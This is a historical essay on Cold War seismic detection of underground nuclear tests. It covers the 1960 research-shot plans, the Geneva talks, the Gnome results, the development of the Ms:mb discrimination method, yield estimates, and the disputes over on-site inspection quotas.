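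The State Department's *Talking Paper*, from early 1960, outlines the first experiments. American engineers would fire three 5 kt explosions at the Nevada Test Site: a nuclear device in hard rock, a nuclear device in tuff and a chemical charge in tuff. Comparing the two shots in tuff would show the effect of the explosive, and comparing the two nuclear shots would show the effect of the rock. One station of the Geneva type and twenty simpler ones would be ready to record the explosions by 1 September 1960.

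Five more Geneva-type stations would follow over the next 6 to 18 months. The Americans would then fire about five more nuclear shots and several large chemical ones, to test the improved instruments and try other locations. The programme would take 18 to 24 months. Officials thought it might improve the Geneva system, but that it might also expose difficulties nobody had yet recognised.

The number of shots soon grew. A panel under the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky settled on twelve. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, later explained that nobody had asked the panel for a minimum, so it had chosen the number it considered desirable.

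### Could a research shot improve a weapon?

The Soviet Union objected that the United States could develop weapons under cover of seismic research. American officials privately accepted part of this objection. According to the State Department record of a secret meeting on 9 June 1960, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that really useful weapons information required elaborate instruments, but that any explosion would at least show whether the device worked.

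As safeguards, the Americans proposed that each country use only designs it had already proven and put the devices into storage early, where the other countries could make sure that nobody altered or exchanged them. The Commission suggested 15 August 1960 as the deadline for storage. Foreign observers could watch everything about the firing but could not look inside the device, and the only instruments near it would be those needed for safety and for measuring the yield. American officials called this the "black box" approach, a name that diplomats later gave to sealed seismic stations.

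The early deadline would have kept a laboratory from using the programme to try out designs it had invented after August, but a laboratory could still have deposited an untested design in August and called it an old one. The observers would have had to take the owner's word that the design had already been tested, which was the point in dispute.

The Soviet suspicion also had some basis in American plans. Richards and Zavales report that the Defense Department intended to add installations to the seismic shots for studying weapons effects, that is, what an explosion does to equipment and structures. Such experiments do not by themselves produce a better bomb, but they have an obvious military use and were hard to reconcile with a promise to install only the minimum of instruments.

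### The joint research talks of May 1960

By spring 1960 a compromise on the whole treaty depended on the research programme. In February the United States had proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, with joint research to lower the limit later. In March the Soviet Union accepted the limit, provided nobody tested below it either. Eisenhower and British prime minister Harold Macmillan replied that they would declare a temporary moratorium on smaller tests once the three powers had signed the treaty and arranged the research. On 3 May the Soviet government agreed to a joint programme with a strictly limited number of nuclear explosions.

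The scientists met in Geneva on 11 May as the Seismic Research Program Advisory Group. Frank Press, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology who had sat on the Berkner panel, led the Americans. Mikhail Sadovsky led the Soviet delegation and H. R. Hulme the British. Jacobson and Stein describe the early sessions as cordial and more candid than previous meetings. The American delegates had instructions to stay out of politics and to avoid giving the Soviet Union a veto over the American programme.

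The American scientists described a plan with about eleven explosions, nuclear and chemical, some of them in cavities. Soviet criticism improved the plan. The Americans agreed that they needed more temporary stations and that each should record for longer at one site.

On 14 May Riznichenko presented the Soviet programme, which relied on large industrial explosions and on models. He also said that "a certain number of co-ordinated nuclear explosions" would "have to be carried out by us". Two days later Sadovsky corrected this statement, saying that the Soviet Union would fire no nuclear devices and that Riznichenko had been referring to the American shots.

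Sadovsky also ruled out any Soviet experiments with cavities, for reasons he openly called political. The Soviet scientists opposed American cavity experiments too, telling Press that it was immoral to look for better ways to hide explosions. The Americans answered that any treaty would remain in doubt until someone had measured how well a cavity hid an explosion. Both governments could see that a large measured reduction would give American opponents of a ban their best argument, but that without a measurement those opponents could go on citing the theoretical factor of 300.

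On 18 May the Soviet delegation objected to the smallest shots in the American plan, which included one nuclear explosion of 500 tons, two of 100 tons and possibly one of 2 kt. The Soviet scientists said that the small shots might look suspicious because the United States was interested in small battlefield weapons. They also argued that stations at useful distances had little chance of recording such shots. Sadovsky wanted to work out how to identify 5 kt explosions before attempting anything smaller.

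The technical argument was sound for distant stations. By the later Nevada formula, a 100-ton explosion has a magnitude of about 3.1 and produces waves about 24 times weaker than those from a 5 kt explosion. Three weeks later Northrup told American officials that the scientists were themselves leaning towards shots of 1 to 50 kt. Jacobson and Stein are more sceptical, and conclude from the objections to both small shots and cavities that the Soviet scientists could not accept experiments that might prove some explosions uncontrollable without radical changes.

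On 7 May Khrushchev announced the capture of an American pilot whose U-2 spy plane had come down over Soviet territory. At a summit in Paris on 16 May he demanded that Eisenhower condemn such flights, and the summit collapsed when Eisenhower refused. The scientists continued their talks, and the British and Americans drafted proposals for exchanging data and personnel. On 27 May Tsarapkin told the diplomatic conference that the Soviet Union had no doubts about the 1958 report and so saw no need for research on its own territory. At the last scientific session, on 30 May, Sadovsky said that test explosions of any kind were pointless until there was a definite prospect of a control system.

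Press argued against publishing separate reports because they would show the world that the scientists had disagreed. Each delegation reported privately to its own diplomats instead.

The failed summit explains only part of this outcome. Sadovsky had ruled out cavity experiments two days before Khrushchev walked out, and the dispute over small shots was about American weapons. But the seismologists probably lost the Soviet chemical explosions because the summit failed. The delegation had freely offered these explosions on 14 May, no one had objected, and they would have given Western seismologists data from Soviet rock.

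### Opening the device

On 2 June Tsarapkin repeated that his country would carry out no underground explosions of any kind, and that the West need not send scientists or equipment. *Atom Ban Talks* (1960), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, adds that he demanded a detailed examination of every device the Americans exploded. Western sources at the conference suspected that Moscow wanted to take the matter away from experts who might agree too much.

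In *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, Press called the demand to open the devices legitimate and thought the two sides could eventually agree on it if Congress approved. He did not think the United States could accept a research programme without cavity tests.

McCone's officials found the request harder to meet than Press suggested. Under the Atomic Energy Act they could show a device to Soviet scientists only after declassifying it, and then any country could learn how it worked. That would have undermined one of the main purposes of a test ban, which was to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The officials considered three ways round the problem:

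- **Old American designs.** Kistiakowsky suggested declassifying gun-type devices, which fire one piece of uranium into another. They were wasteful of uranium, so few countries could have afforded to copy them, but the Commission's experts could not make one with a yield below 1 kt.
- **British devices.** Penney had mentioned some very old ones. Under American law, however, any nuclear device brought into the country became American property and secret. McCone also doubted that Britain had the range of yields the programme needed.
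- **Soviet devices.** American staff would have had to transport and handle bombs of unknown design, which McCone considered an unacceptable safety risk.

Philip Farley of the State Department proposed asking Congress to let the Soviet Union see particular devices without making them public. At the end of June, senior officials drafted a plan to use devices from all three powers under a joint resolution of Congress.

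The United States could also have fired the shots without Soviet consent. One option before the June meeting was to announce dates for several of them and go ahead even without an agreement on safeguards. Eisenhower did not take it. On 28 May Khrushchev had warned that the Soviet Union would test if the United States did, and the administration did not want to change its policy during a presidential election. According to Jacobson and Stein, Eisenhower intended to announce the resumption of testing if Richard Nixon won. When John Kennedy won, Eisenhower left the decision to him.

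Kennedy's negotiators returned to Geneva on 21 March 1961 and offered to seek legislation that would let Soviet inspectors examine the inside of devices used for seismic research. Tsarapkin had demanded this access nine months earlier. Instead of addressing the offer, he denounced the French tests and proposed putting the control system under a council of three, with one Soviet member, that could act only unanimously.

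The State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* reproduces an April memorandum in which John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, described another option. The United States could fire nuclear devices only for seismic research and put off any decision on weapons tests. McCloy expected this to cause less outcry than resuming weapons tests, but also to put less pressure on Moscow to sign a test ban treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission thought it could fire the first shot about ten weeks after a decision, so an order in late April would have led to an explosion in early July. On 2 May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council asked McCloy to prepare recommendations on future testing. The United States had fired no research shot when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

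### What Gnome revealed

On 10 December 1961, the 3 kt Gnome shot gave seismologists a nuclear explosion in a new rock, salt, and a new region, New Mexico. The device was buried about 350 m deep. Gnome was part of Project Plowshare, the American programme on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, but the planners of the seismic research had also expected to learn from it. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded the explosion.

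The explosion produced stronger signals than a shot in tuff would have, although American physicists had expected weaker ones. Richards and Zavales call this the first clear sign to the Americans that the relation between magnitude and yield could vary greatly from region to region. The rock around the device affects how much energy goes into seismic waves, and the rock along their path affects how much of that energy reaches a station.

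The calculated position of the Gnome explosion was also wrong. Seismologists convert arrival times into distances using tables of expected travel times. Gnome showed that wave speeds in the crust differ between regions, so a single table gives false distances. The Soviet proposal of February 1960 would have allowed inspectors to search 200 square kilometres around the calculated position, a circle with a radius of about 8 km. A P-wave covers that distance in roughly a second, so small timing errors could put the real site outside the circle, and Gnome's site was outside it.

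The nuclear explosion's calculated depth was about 130 km, hundreds of times too deep. Depth is hard to calculate from distant stations because waves arrive sooner if an event is either deeper or earlier. The Soviet criteria ruled out inspection of any event deeper than 60 km, since nobody could drill that far. A monitoring system would therefore have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

Seismologists can correct errors in the calculated position once they have recorded an explosion at a known place and time in the region. Richards and Zavales ask how much confidence anyone could have in the corrections for a region where no such explosion had been recorded. A large enough chemical explosion would have served this purpose, so the Soviet explosions that Tsarapkin cancelled in May 1960 could have provided this information for parts of the Soviet Union. But seismologists needed a nuclear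 explosion to find out how strong a nuclear explosion's signal would be.

Later American tests showed that signal strength depends heavily on the surrounding material. An explosion in alluvium, or loose sediment, produced a signal a seventh as strong as one in tuff and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. The signal in granite was therefore about twice as strong as in tuff, whereas the calculations of 1959 had suggested that it might be several times weaker. Physicists had been wrong about the direction of the effect in both salt and granite. Alluvium would help a country hide a banned test, since a 14 kt explosion there would look like a 1 kt explosion in granite, but the explosion would probably leave a visible hollow at the surface.

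### The Soviet and French underground tests

After September 1961, seismologists could also study other countries' explosions. The first Soviet underground test, on 11 October, had a magnitude of about 4.8. The formula Romney was apparently using at the time gives a yield of about 22 kt for that magnitude, while the one published in 1992 for the Soviet test site gives about 3 kt. An American seismologist using Romney's formula would therefore have overestimated the yield about sevenfold, and would have thought the smallest explosion that foreign stations could detect in Kazakhstan was about seven times larger than it really was. A Swedish report of 1962 apparently identified the event as a nuclear explosion, but few lists of Soviet tests included it until the 1980s.

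The next Soviet underground test, on 2 February 1962, drew far more attention. The Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day and estimated its yield at 40 to 50 kt. Supporters of a test ban welcomed the speed of the announcement. The test was fairly easy to recognise because it was large and took place in a region with few earthquakes. On 1 May several of the Coast and Geodetic Survey's new stations recorded a French underground test in Algeria, which seismologists estimated at 30 to 50 kt.

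These tests showed that stations outside a country could detect underground explosions of this size from beyond the shadow zone. The tests were much less useful for working out how signal strength depends on yield, because the Soviet and French governments kept the yields secret. American seismologists did know the yield, rock and exact position of Gnome, as they would have for the research shots planned for 1960.

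## How much seismic detection improved by 1961, 1963 and the early 1970s

When the Conference of Experts ended in August 1958, seismologists had usable records of one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. When the moratorium ended three years later, they had good records of three. They had several dozen by July 1963, when the three powers agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and hundreds by the early 1970s.

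Four measures show how far monitoring improved: the smallest explosion a network could detect, the method of identifying events, the number of Soviet events left unidentified each year, and the yield that seismologists assigned to a given magnitude. Most of the figures up to 1963 are forecasts for networks that nobody had built, while those for the early 1970s come from working stations.

### The last weeks of the moratorium

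The 1958 experts had expected first motion to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Developments in field of detection and identification of nuclear explosions (Project Vela)* (1962) records what American seismologists could do three years later. It prints the congressional hearings of 25 to 27 July 1961, held five weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing. Richards and Zavales use Romney's evidence at these hearings for their figures on the Fort Sill array, which could detect events of magnitude 4 but reliably identify only those of about 5 kt or more.

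First motion was still the main identification test, and the Americans had made the rule for reading it stricter since 1958. Under the stricter rule, identification in August 1961 was worse than the experts had expected.

American officials wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which they took to be enough to cover about 30 per cent of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75. That implies about 67 unidentified events a year. They believed about 100 shallow earthquakes above that magnitude occurred there each year, so they expected to identify only about a third of them.

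### The recount of Soviet earthquakes

On 7 July 1962 the Defense Department released the first Vela results. According to the State Department's summary, they implied that identification might be easier than earlier studies had indicated. Much of the improvement came from recounting earthquakes, because the old estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had been extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936. On 25 July William Foster, director of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave a congressional subcommittee revised figures based on newer and better data.

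| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year | Old estimate | 1962 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | about 40 |
| Above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | 170 |

Under the rule that earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, there should be 5.6 times as many above magnitude 4.0 as above 4.75. The old estimates gave a ratio of six, but the new ones gave only about four. Either small Soviet earthquakes were rarer than the rule implied, or the newer records were still missing some.

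The recount made the 1959 forecasts look much too high. By the formula American officials used, a 5 kt explosion had a magnitude of about 4.4. Interpolating between the new figures gives about 80 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year of that size or larger. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from 5 kt explosions. His lowest figure, though it included China, was higher than the new total for all shallow Soviet earthquakes of that size or larger.

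In August 1962 American negotiators expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union, about a fifth of the 67 implied by their earlier position. About three-quarters of the fall came from the recount, which put the number of earthquakes at 40 a year. If the stations had still failed to identify two-thirds of them, about 27 would have remained unidentified. Better identification accounts for the rest of the fall.

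The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* reproduces a higher estimate, from a note that McCone, by then director of the CIA, made of a conversation with Foster in February 1963. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought that intelligence from other sources could eliminate perhaps half of them. The note gives no lower limit of magnitude. If Foster meant everything above magnitude 4.0, his figure was about a quarter of the 170 earthquakes in the recount, roughly the same share as 10 to 15 out of 40, so the two estimates would be compatible.

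### How large the gain looked in 1962 and 1963

The fivefold to tenfold gain in signal-to-noise ratio that Vela found in deep boreholes corresponds to 0.7 to 1 unit of magnitude. By the later Nevada formula, it would let a station record an explosion with a yield 7 to 17 times smaller. This result, like the gain from filtering array records, came from experimental stations, and a network would have gained as much only if most of its posts had been equipped the same way.

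Some officials thought the gains modest. At Kennedy's meeting on 1 August 1962, transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001), former defense secretary Robert Lovett spoke of "some improvement" but "no scientific breakthrough." Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, described a system of about 80 posts, some 25 of them seismic, in place of the 180 then planned. He expected it to perform as well as the Geneva system was originally supposed to. With fewer posts inside the Soviet Union, however, it would be slightly worse at identifying explosions, and another participant added that it would locate them less accurately.

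Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the Air Force's detection centre, thought the new results would allow fewer stations and probably fewer inspections. According to *Memorandum of Discussion Prepared by McCone, July 27*, Northrup felt that Foster and others had told Congress about the improvements without mentioning that the same research showed new ways to deceive the system. The research had also shown that seismographs located events less accurately than people had thought. Northrup's handling of the information angered his superiors, who ordered his removal but withdrew the order when five key people were ready to resign.

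Estimates of the smallest explosion a network would detect depended heavily on the rock. *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26* records that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, put the threshold at about 14 kt. A Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze soon estimated it at 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the system under consideration would detect most explosions down to 1 kt in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff and 20 kt in alluvium.

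In a note of February 1963, McCone attributed to Foster a threshold of 10 to 20 kt in tuff, which doesn't fit the other estimates. McCone probably confused tuff with alluvium. In the same conversation, Foster said that an explosion of that size would make the surface sink, as explosions in alluvium tend to do.

### Comparing surface waves with body waves

In 1963 the American draft treaty still relied on first motion and depth to show that an event was an earthquake. First motion turned out to be very unreliable, because P-waves often grow gradually out of the noise.

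The method that replaced it compares the size of an event's surface waves with the size of its body waves, the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Seismologists call it the Ms:mb method, after the two magnitudes it uses. An analyst takes three steps:

1. Measure the P-waves at distant stations and calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb. P-waves vibrate roughly once a second.
2. Measure the surface waves, which vibrate about once every 20 seconds, and calculate the surface-wave magnitude, Ms.
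3. Plot Ms against mb. Earthquakes cluster along one line and explosions along a lower one, because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with the same mb.

The difference comes from how explosions and earthquakes release energy. An explosion pushes outward from a small zone for a fraction of a second and puts much of its seismic energy into short, quick waves. An earthquake slides one block of rock past another over a larger area and for longer, which is better at producing slow surface waves. Analysts using this method measure the height of the waves, so they do not need to read the first swing of a P-wave.

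The idea took several years to develop. In January 1959 the Berkner panel estimated that surface waves could identify at least 25 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. One test used the ratio of Love to Rayleigh waves. Another used the mix of frequencies, which differed systematically between earthquakes and explosions in horizontal long-period records from Palisades in New York and from Pasadena and Berkeley in California. This difference was "striking", according to the State Department text, but the panel could say only that it would identify at least 10 per cent of earthquakes. Neither test compared surface waves with body waves.

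In 1962 Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who studied quarry blasts, pointed out that records of underground nuclear explosions often had a strong P-wave but no S-wave, the slower body wave that shakes rock from side to side. He called this pattern the "lonesome P". The missing S-wave was a poor test for explosions on its own because many explosions did produce S-waves. Seismologists turned the idea into a reliable method only in the 1990s, using waves recorded closer to the source.

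In June 1963, six weeks before the final test-ban talks opened in Moscow, James Brune, Alvaro Espinosa and Jack Oliver published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. They matched events whose short-period waves were the same size at nearby stations, then compared the surface waves. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. Alsop's report on the Lamont research for Vela gives the same result, but only for "most but not all" of the earthquakes. Under a test-ban treaty, each exception would have been a suspicious event.

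Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then made the comparison using the standard magnitudes that observatories already calculated. Longshot, an underground nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had an Ms of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves about 160 times larger. Liebermann and Pomeroy also applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and identified both as nuclear explosions.

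The Caltech magazine reported that the Caltech and Columbia researchers had found a consistent difference between nuclear tests in Nevada and Alaska and earthquakes in Japan, Alaska and Canada. In Nevada the gap was much narrower than at Longshot. A 1971 study by Lambert and Alexander found that the lines for explosions and earthquakes there were 0.8 magnitude units apart, so the surface waves of earthquakes were on average about six times larger than those of explosions. The study still separated the two groups reliably below mb 4, with no sign that they merged in smaller events. Its results came out several years later.

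Explosions can also release strain already stored in the rock and so produce some earthquake-like waves. *A Comparative Study of the Elastic Wave Radiation from Earthquakes* (1972) analysed the surface waves of two explosions, Bilby and Shoal, and of an earthquake 60 km from Shoal. At long periods, slip on a fault explained the earthquake's waves, while the explosions' waves fitted an outward push equal in all directions combined with a pattern like that of fault slip. A large fault-like part makes an explosion look more like an earthquake, so seismologists had to test the method on many explosions before they could trust it.

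The main difficulty with small explosions was recording their surface waves at all. In *Initial Discrimination Results from the Norwegian Seismic Array*, Filson and Bungum (1972) used a large new array in Norway to study events in central Asia and western Russia. The array's main use was to find weak surface waves. The researchers aligned and added the records from many seismometers so that waves from one direction reinforced each other, then searched the result for the expected shape of the signal.

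By the early 1970s the standardized network's records were good enough for seismologists to use the Ms:mb method routinely worldwide for events down to mb 4.5. In 1983, Lynn Sykes and two colleagues showed that depth or a position well out to sea was enough to identify 90 per cent of events of that size as earthquakes. The Ms:mb method could identify the other 10 per cent. Richards and Zavales put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or greater at about 7,500 a year worldwide. By the tenfold rule, some 2,400 of them would reach 4.5, so analysts would need to compare the surface and body waves of only about 240 events a year.

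### What magnitude 4.75 meant in kilotons

In 1960, American officials proposed a treaty limit of magnitude 4.75 because they thought it corresponded to a yield of 19 or 20 kt. Seismologists later published separate formulas for the Nevada Test Site (1981) and for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan (1992). The table shows the yield each formula gives for the same magnitude.

| Magnitude | American formula of about 1960 | Nevada, 1981 | Eastern Kazakhstan, 1992 |
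|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.4 kt | 1.3 kt | 0.25 kt |
| 4.5 | 7.9 kt | 5.2 kt | 1.2 kt |
| 4.75 | 19 kt | 10.6 kt | 2.5 kt |

At magnitude 4.0, the old formula was nearly right for Nevada. At 4.75 it gave almost twice the true yield there and more than seven times the true yield in Kazakhstan. A treaty with the proposed limit would have allowed American tests about four times as powerful as the Soviet ones. The Soviet Union accepted the limit on 19 March 1960, sixteen days after its TNT explosion in Kirgizia produced an unexpectedly strong signal. Soviet seismologists may have suspected that the limit would restrict their country more than the United States, but they had no underground nuclear test to prove it.

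The 1958 estimate was closer to the truth for Soviet territory than the revised one. If the signal grows in proportion to yield, Rainier's original magnitude of 4.25 implies a magnitude of about 4.7 for a 5 kt explosion. The seismic events the Americans described were therefore almost the same size before and after they raised the identification threshold from 5 kt to 20 kt. Most of the apparent loss came from assigning a higher yield to events of that size, and this correction went in the wrong direction for the main Soviet test site. The experts of 1958 were lucky, since they knew nothing about the rock in Kazakhstan.

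Later records show one reason for the difference between the two sites. Observatories calculate when an event happened by subtracting the expected travel time of its waves from their arrival time. *ISC origin times for announced and presumed underground nuclear explosions*, a Livermore report, found that the calculated times of explosions at various test sites were 0.4 to 2.8 seconds before the exact minute, and were earliest for the Soviet sites. If testers fired on the minute, waves from the Soviet sites must have travelled faster than expected. Rock that carries waves quickly is usually cooler and absorbs less of their energy, so an explosion there produces a stronger distant signal than one of the same yield in Nevada.

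The next table brings the four dates together. The entries for 1958 and 1963 describe proposed systems.

| | August 1958 | August 1961 | July 1963 | Early 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest explosions | Detection at about 1 kt; 90% identification at 5 kt | Magnitude 4 detected at Fort Sill; identification from about 5 kt | Detection at 1 kt in granite, 2–6 kt in tuff, 20 kt in alluvium | Detection and identification at magnitude 4.5 worldwide; below 4 in Nevada |
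| Main identification method | First motion, at least twice the noise | First motion, at least three times the noise | First motion and depth | Depth, position at sea and Ms:mb |
| Unidentified events a year | 35 above 5 kt in the Soviet Union and China (Bethe panel) | About 67 above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union | 10–15 above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union | About zero above 5 kt in the Soviet Union and China |
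| Yield at magnitude 4.75 | About 5 kt, from Rainier | 19–20 kt | 19–20 kt in tuff, but known to vary with rock and region | Later formulas: about 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt in Kazakhstan |

### How much the moratorium contributed

The negotiations shaped the research agenda more than the absence of tests did. Before the moratorium began, the Bethe panel had asked for special explosions and the Geneva experts had recommended new instruments for existing observatories. The Berkner panel made its proposals in response to data from October 1958. The National Research Council lists Vela's goals as a lower detection threshold, effective identification criteria and better on-site inspection, supported by more accurate location of events. The talks had stalled mainly over these issues. Governments could have negotiated about them while still testing, but without the talks the answers would have been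 less urgent.

It is harder to tell how much of the funding was due to the moratorium. Large-scale funding began during the moratorium, and the expansion of May 1960 came as diplomats were planning joint research. But the American government also wanted to know about foreign underground tests, which would have justified some spending even without a moratorium. The funding also outlasted the moratorium. In 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named four safeguards that the military wanted in return for supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty, including better American monitoring and a continuing programme of underground tests.

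Few results were ready by September 1961. Researchers had tested decoupling with TNT, installed the first array and started work on surface waves. The 1962 findings on boreholes, array filtering and ocean-floor instruments did not depend on new nuclear tests. Neither did the recount of Soviet earthquakes, which required only better earthquake records and could have begun in 1958. If Vela had started a year earlier, some of this work would probably have reached the negotiators before the moratorium ended.

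Other findings did require explosions. An identification method has to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and during the moratorium seismologists recorded thousands of earthquakes but no new nuclear shots except a few French ones in the atmosphere. The study by Brune and his colleagues used 35 explosions. Rainier and the underground shots of October 1958 add up to about nine, so unless the study included chemical charges, roughly 26 of the explosions came after American testing resumed.

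Vela's researchers used those tests. United ElectroDynamics' *SEDAN. Long Range Seismic Measurements of VELA-UNIFORM Project 8.4* presents short-period and long-period records of a shot in alluvium on 6 July 1962, and the company produced a similar report on the Merrimac shot. Researchers also needed nuclear explosions to observe Gnome's unexpectedly strong signal, the difference between granite and alluvium, and the decoupling factor measured in Sterling.

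Some of this knowledge might have come sooner if the three powers had agreed on the dozen research shots planned in 1960. The shots would have covered several kinds of rock, with new instruments already in place. The Lamont seismologists might then have noticed the weak surface waves a year or two earlier. A dozen shots are less likely to have made the method reliable worldwide, which took explosions in Nevada, Alaska and Algeria and several years of comparison with earthquakes.

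Richards and Zavales conclude that the great improvements came after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, when governments had to monitor one another's underground tests. They are right about identification, because seismologists made the Ms:mb method a routine tool only in the later 1960s, and nothing available in July 1963 could have replaced it. Their date fits the number of unidentified events less well, because the American estimate had already fallen from about 67 to between 10 and 15 by August 1962.

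They also write that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. The claim holds for a ban on explosions above magnitude 4.75. ACDA, which Foster directed, notes in its history of the period that around 1964 people usually took 4.75 as the level at which seismic means alone could detect and identify a test. But the United States had dropped that limit in 1962 and was asking for a ban on all tests. For explosions down to magnitude 4, which Richards and Zavales treat as the desired capability in their conclusion, the evidence from the period comes from Nevada, and the standardized network still needed more stations in Eurasia.

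More speculatively, they estimate that the Geneva system could have monitored the world down to mb 3, ten times better than the stated aim. They base this on the performance of later networks, which had better instruments and computers than a control post of the early 1960s would have had. A Geneva system built in 1960 would probably have reached that level only after years of improvement.

Congress was still asking in 1971 how well the methods worked. In *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Seismic Technology*, Smith (1971) told General Alexander Haig at the White House that the committee would begin public hearings that October on advances in distinguishing earthquakes from explosions.

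### Earth science and monitoring today

Vela benefited the earth sciences regardless of any treaty. Its standardized network let seismologists compare an earthquake's waves at stations all over the world. In 1967 Sykes used first motions recorded by the network to study the faults that cut across mid-ocean ridges. The directions of slip matched those predicted by the theory that the sea floor spreads outward from the ridges. First motion worked better here than for monitoring a test ban, because Sykes could choose earthquakes large enough to give clear readings.

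The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 led to a monitoring system with 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the 1960 design for the Geneva system. Fifty send data continuously, and 120 supply it on request. Richards and Zavales put the continuous network's threshold at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the later formulas still hold for such small events, that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 150 tons in Nevada or 25 tons in eastern Kazakhstan.

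A country could still try decoupling. With the decoupling factor of 70 usually given for Sterling, a fully decoupled explosion of about 7 kt in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude near 3.25. By RAND's rule, the explosion would need a cavity about 100 m across.

Monitoring has continued to improve since 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier* describes a 2017 Los Alamos review that found "technological and scientific revolutions" in seismology, acoustics and the detection of radioactive material. The treaty is still not in force, and disputes over compliance continue. According to Princeton's announcement of a seminar by Richards, the United States accused China on 6 February 2026 of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 that did not comply with the treaty.

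## Why better seismology did not settle on-site inspection

In 1961 the United States wanted 20 on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. Over the next two years American estimates of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 fell from about 67 a year to between 10 and 15. The Americans cut their demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet government still offered only two or three. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) blames this disagreement over numbers for the failure of a comprehensive ban. On paper the gap looks small enough that the two governments could have compromised.

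### What an inspection team would do

Bacher argued in 1962 that even a very good network could only give grounds for suspecting an underground explosion, and that someone would then have to search the area. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* reports that American experts also concluded that year that there was no prospect of identifying an event as an explosion "by seismic means alone". Better seismology could shorten the list of suspicious events, but the Americans did not expect it to prove a violation.

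In January 1963 William Foster, the American disarmament director, gave Soviet negotiators an outline of how inspections would work. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* reproduces it:

1. The Executive Officer of the control system certifies that the stations have located an event and that it remains unidentified under agreed criteria. Great depth, a deep-ocean position or a link to a larger earthquake rules out many events.
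2. The United States and Britain choose which of the certified Soviet events to inspect. The Soviet Union chooses among the American and British ones.
3. The host government may not object unless the other side has used up its quota for the year.
4. The team flies low over the area, searches the ground for radioactive debris and other signs of a test, and drills if necessary. Observers from the host country watch.

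Under a 1961 American proposal, half of each inspection team visiting the Soviet Union would be American or British, and the other half would come from countries allied with neither side. An American or a Briton would lead the team. By 1963 the United States was also willing to accept an international team chosen by the Executive Officer, with no members from the host country.

The size of the search area depended on the seismic network. In 1961 the Americans proposed areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming 19 internationally staffed stations inside the Soviet Union. With the few automatic stations under discussion in 1963, Foster's outline put the area at 700 to 800 square kilometres, a circle about 15 km in radius. That is almost four times the area the 1958 experts had expected a team to search. Giving up stations on Soviet soil made a treaty easier for Moscow to accept, but the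 larger search areas made each inspection less likely to find anything.

### Triggers, vetoes and quotas

At the Conference of Experts in 1958, the Western scientists wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet scientists wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with each member able to veto a visit, which would let the country under suspicion block the inspection. Under the Western plan, the number of visits would depend on how many earthquakes the network failed to identify, which Moscow could not control.

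The criteria for choosing which events to inspect mattered just as much. In Technical Working Group II, at the end of 1959, the Soviet delegation proposed to classify an event as an earthquake if it occurred in a densely populated area or too deep for anyone to drill. Of the remaining events, only those with positive signs of an explosion would qualify for inspection. The Western scientists replied that no such signs existed. They were right about the methods of the time, since first motion could identify earthquakes but not explosions, so the Soviet rule would have left almost nothing to inspect.

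The Western rule made an event eligible for inspection unless seismologists could show that it was an earthquake. The Soviet side complained that this would make most recorded events eligible. By American estimates, this complaint was also correct, since the joint table of September 1959 had predicted that stations would fail to identify hundreds of small Soviet earthquakes a year. Each side's rule put the burden of proof on the other, and seismologists in 1959 could not meet that burden under either rule.

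One possible compromise was a quota, which would limit the number of inspections but allow no vetoes and not require both sides to agree that a particular event was suspicious. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and allow inspection of about 30 per cent of unidentified events. The Americans expected this to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and 20 in the United States and Britain together. Richards and Zavales write that the Americans considered this enough to deter cheating.

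Five days later Tsarapkin answered with temporary criteria for the first two or three years. Besides the limits on area and depth, he would exclude any event that seismologists established within 48 hours to be the foreshock or aftershock of an earthquake. This would have removed many harmless events, but a tester could have tried to evade inspection by preparing a bomb, waiting for a large earthquake nearby and firing the bomb among the aftershocks.

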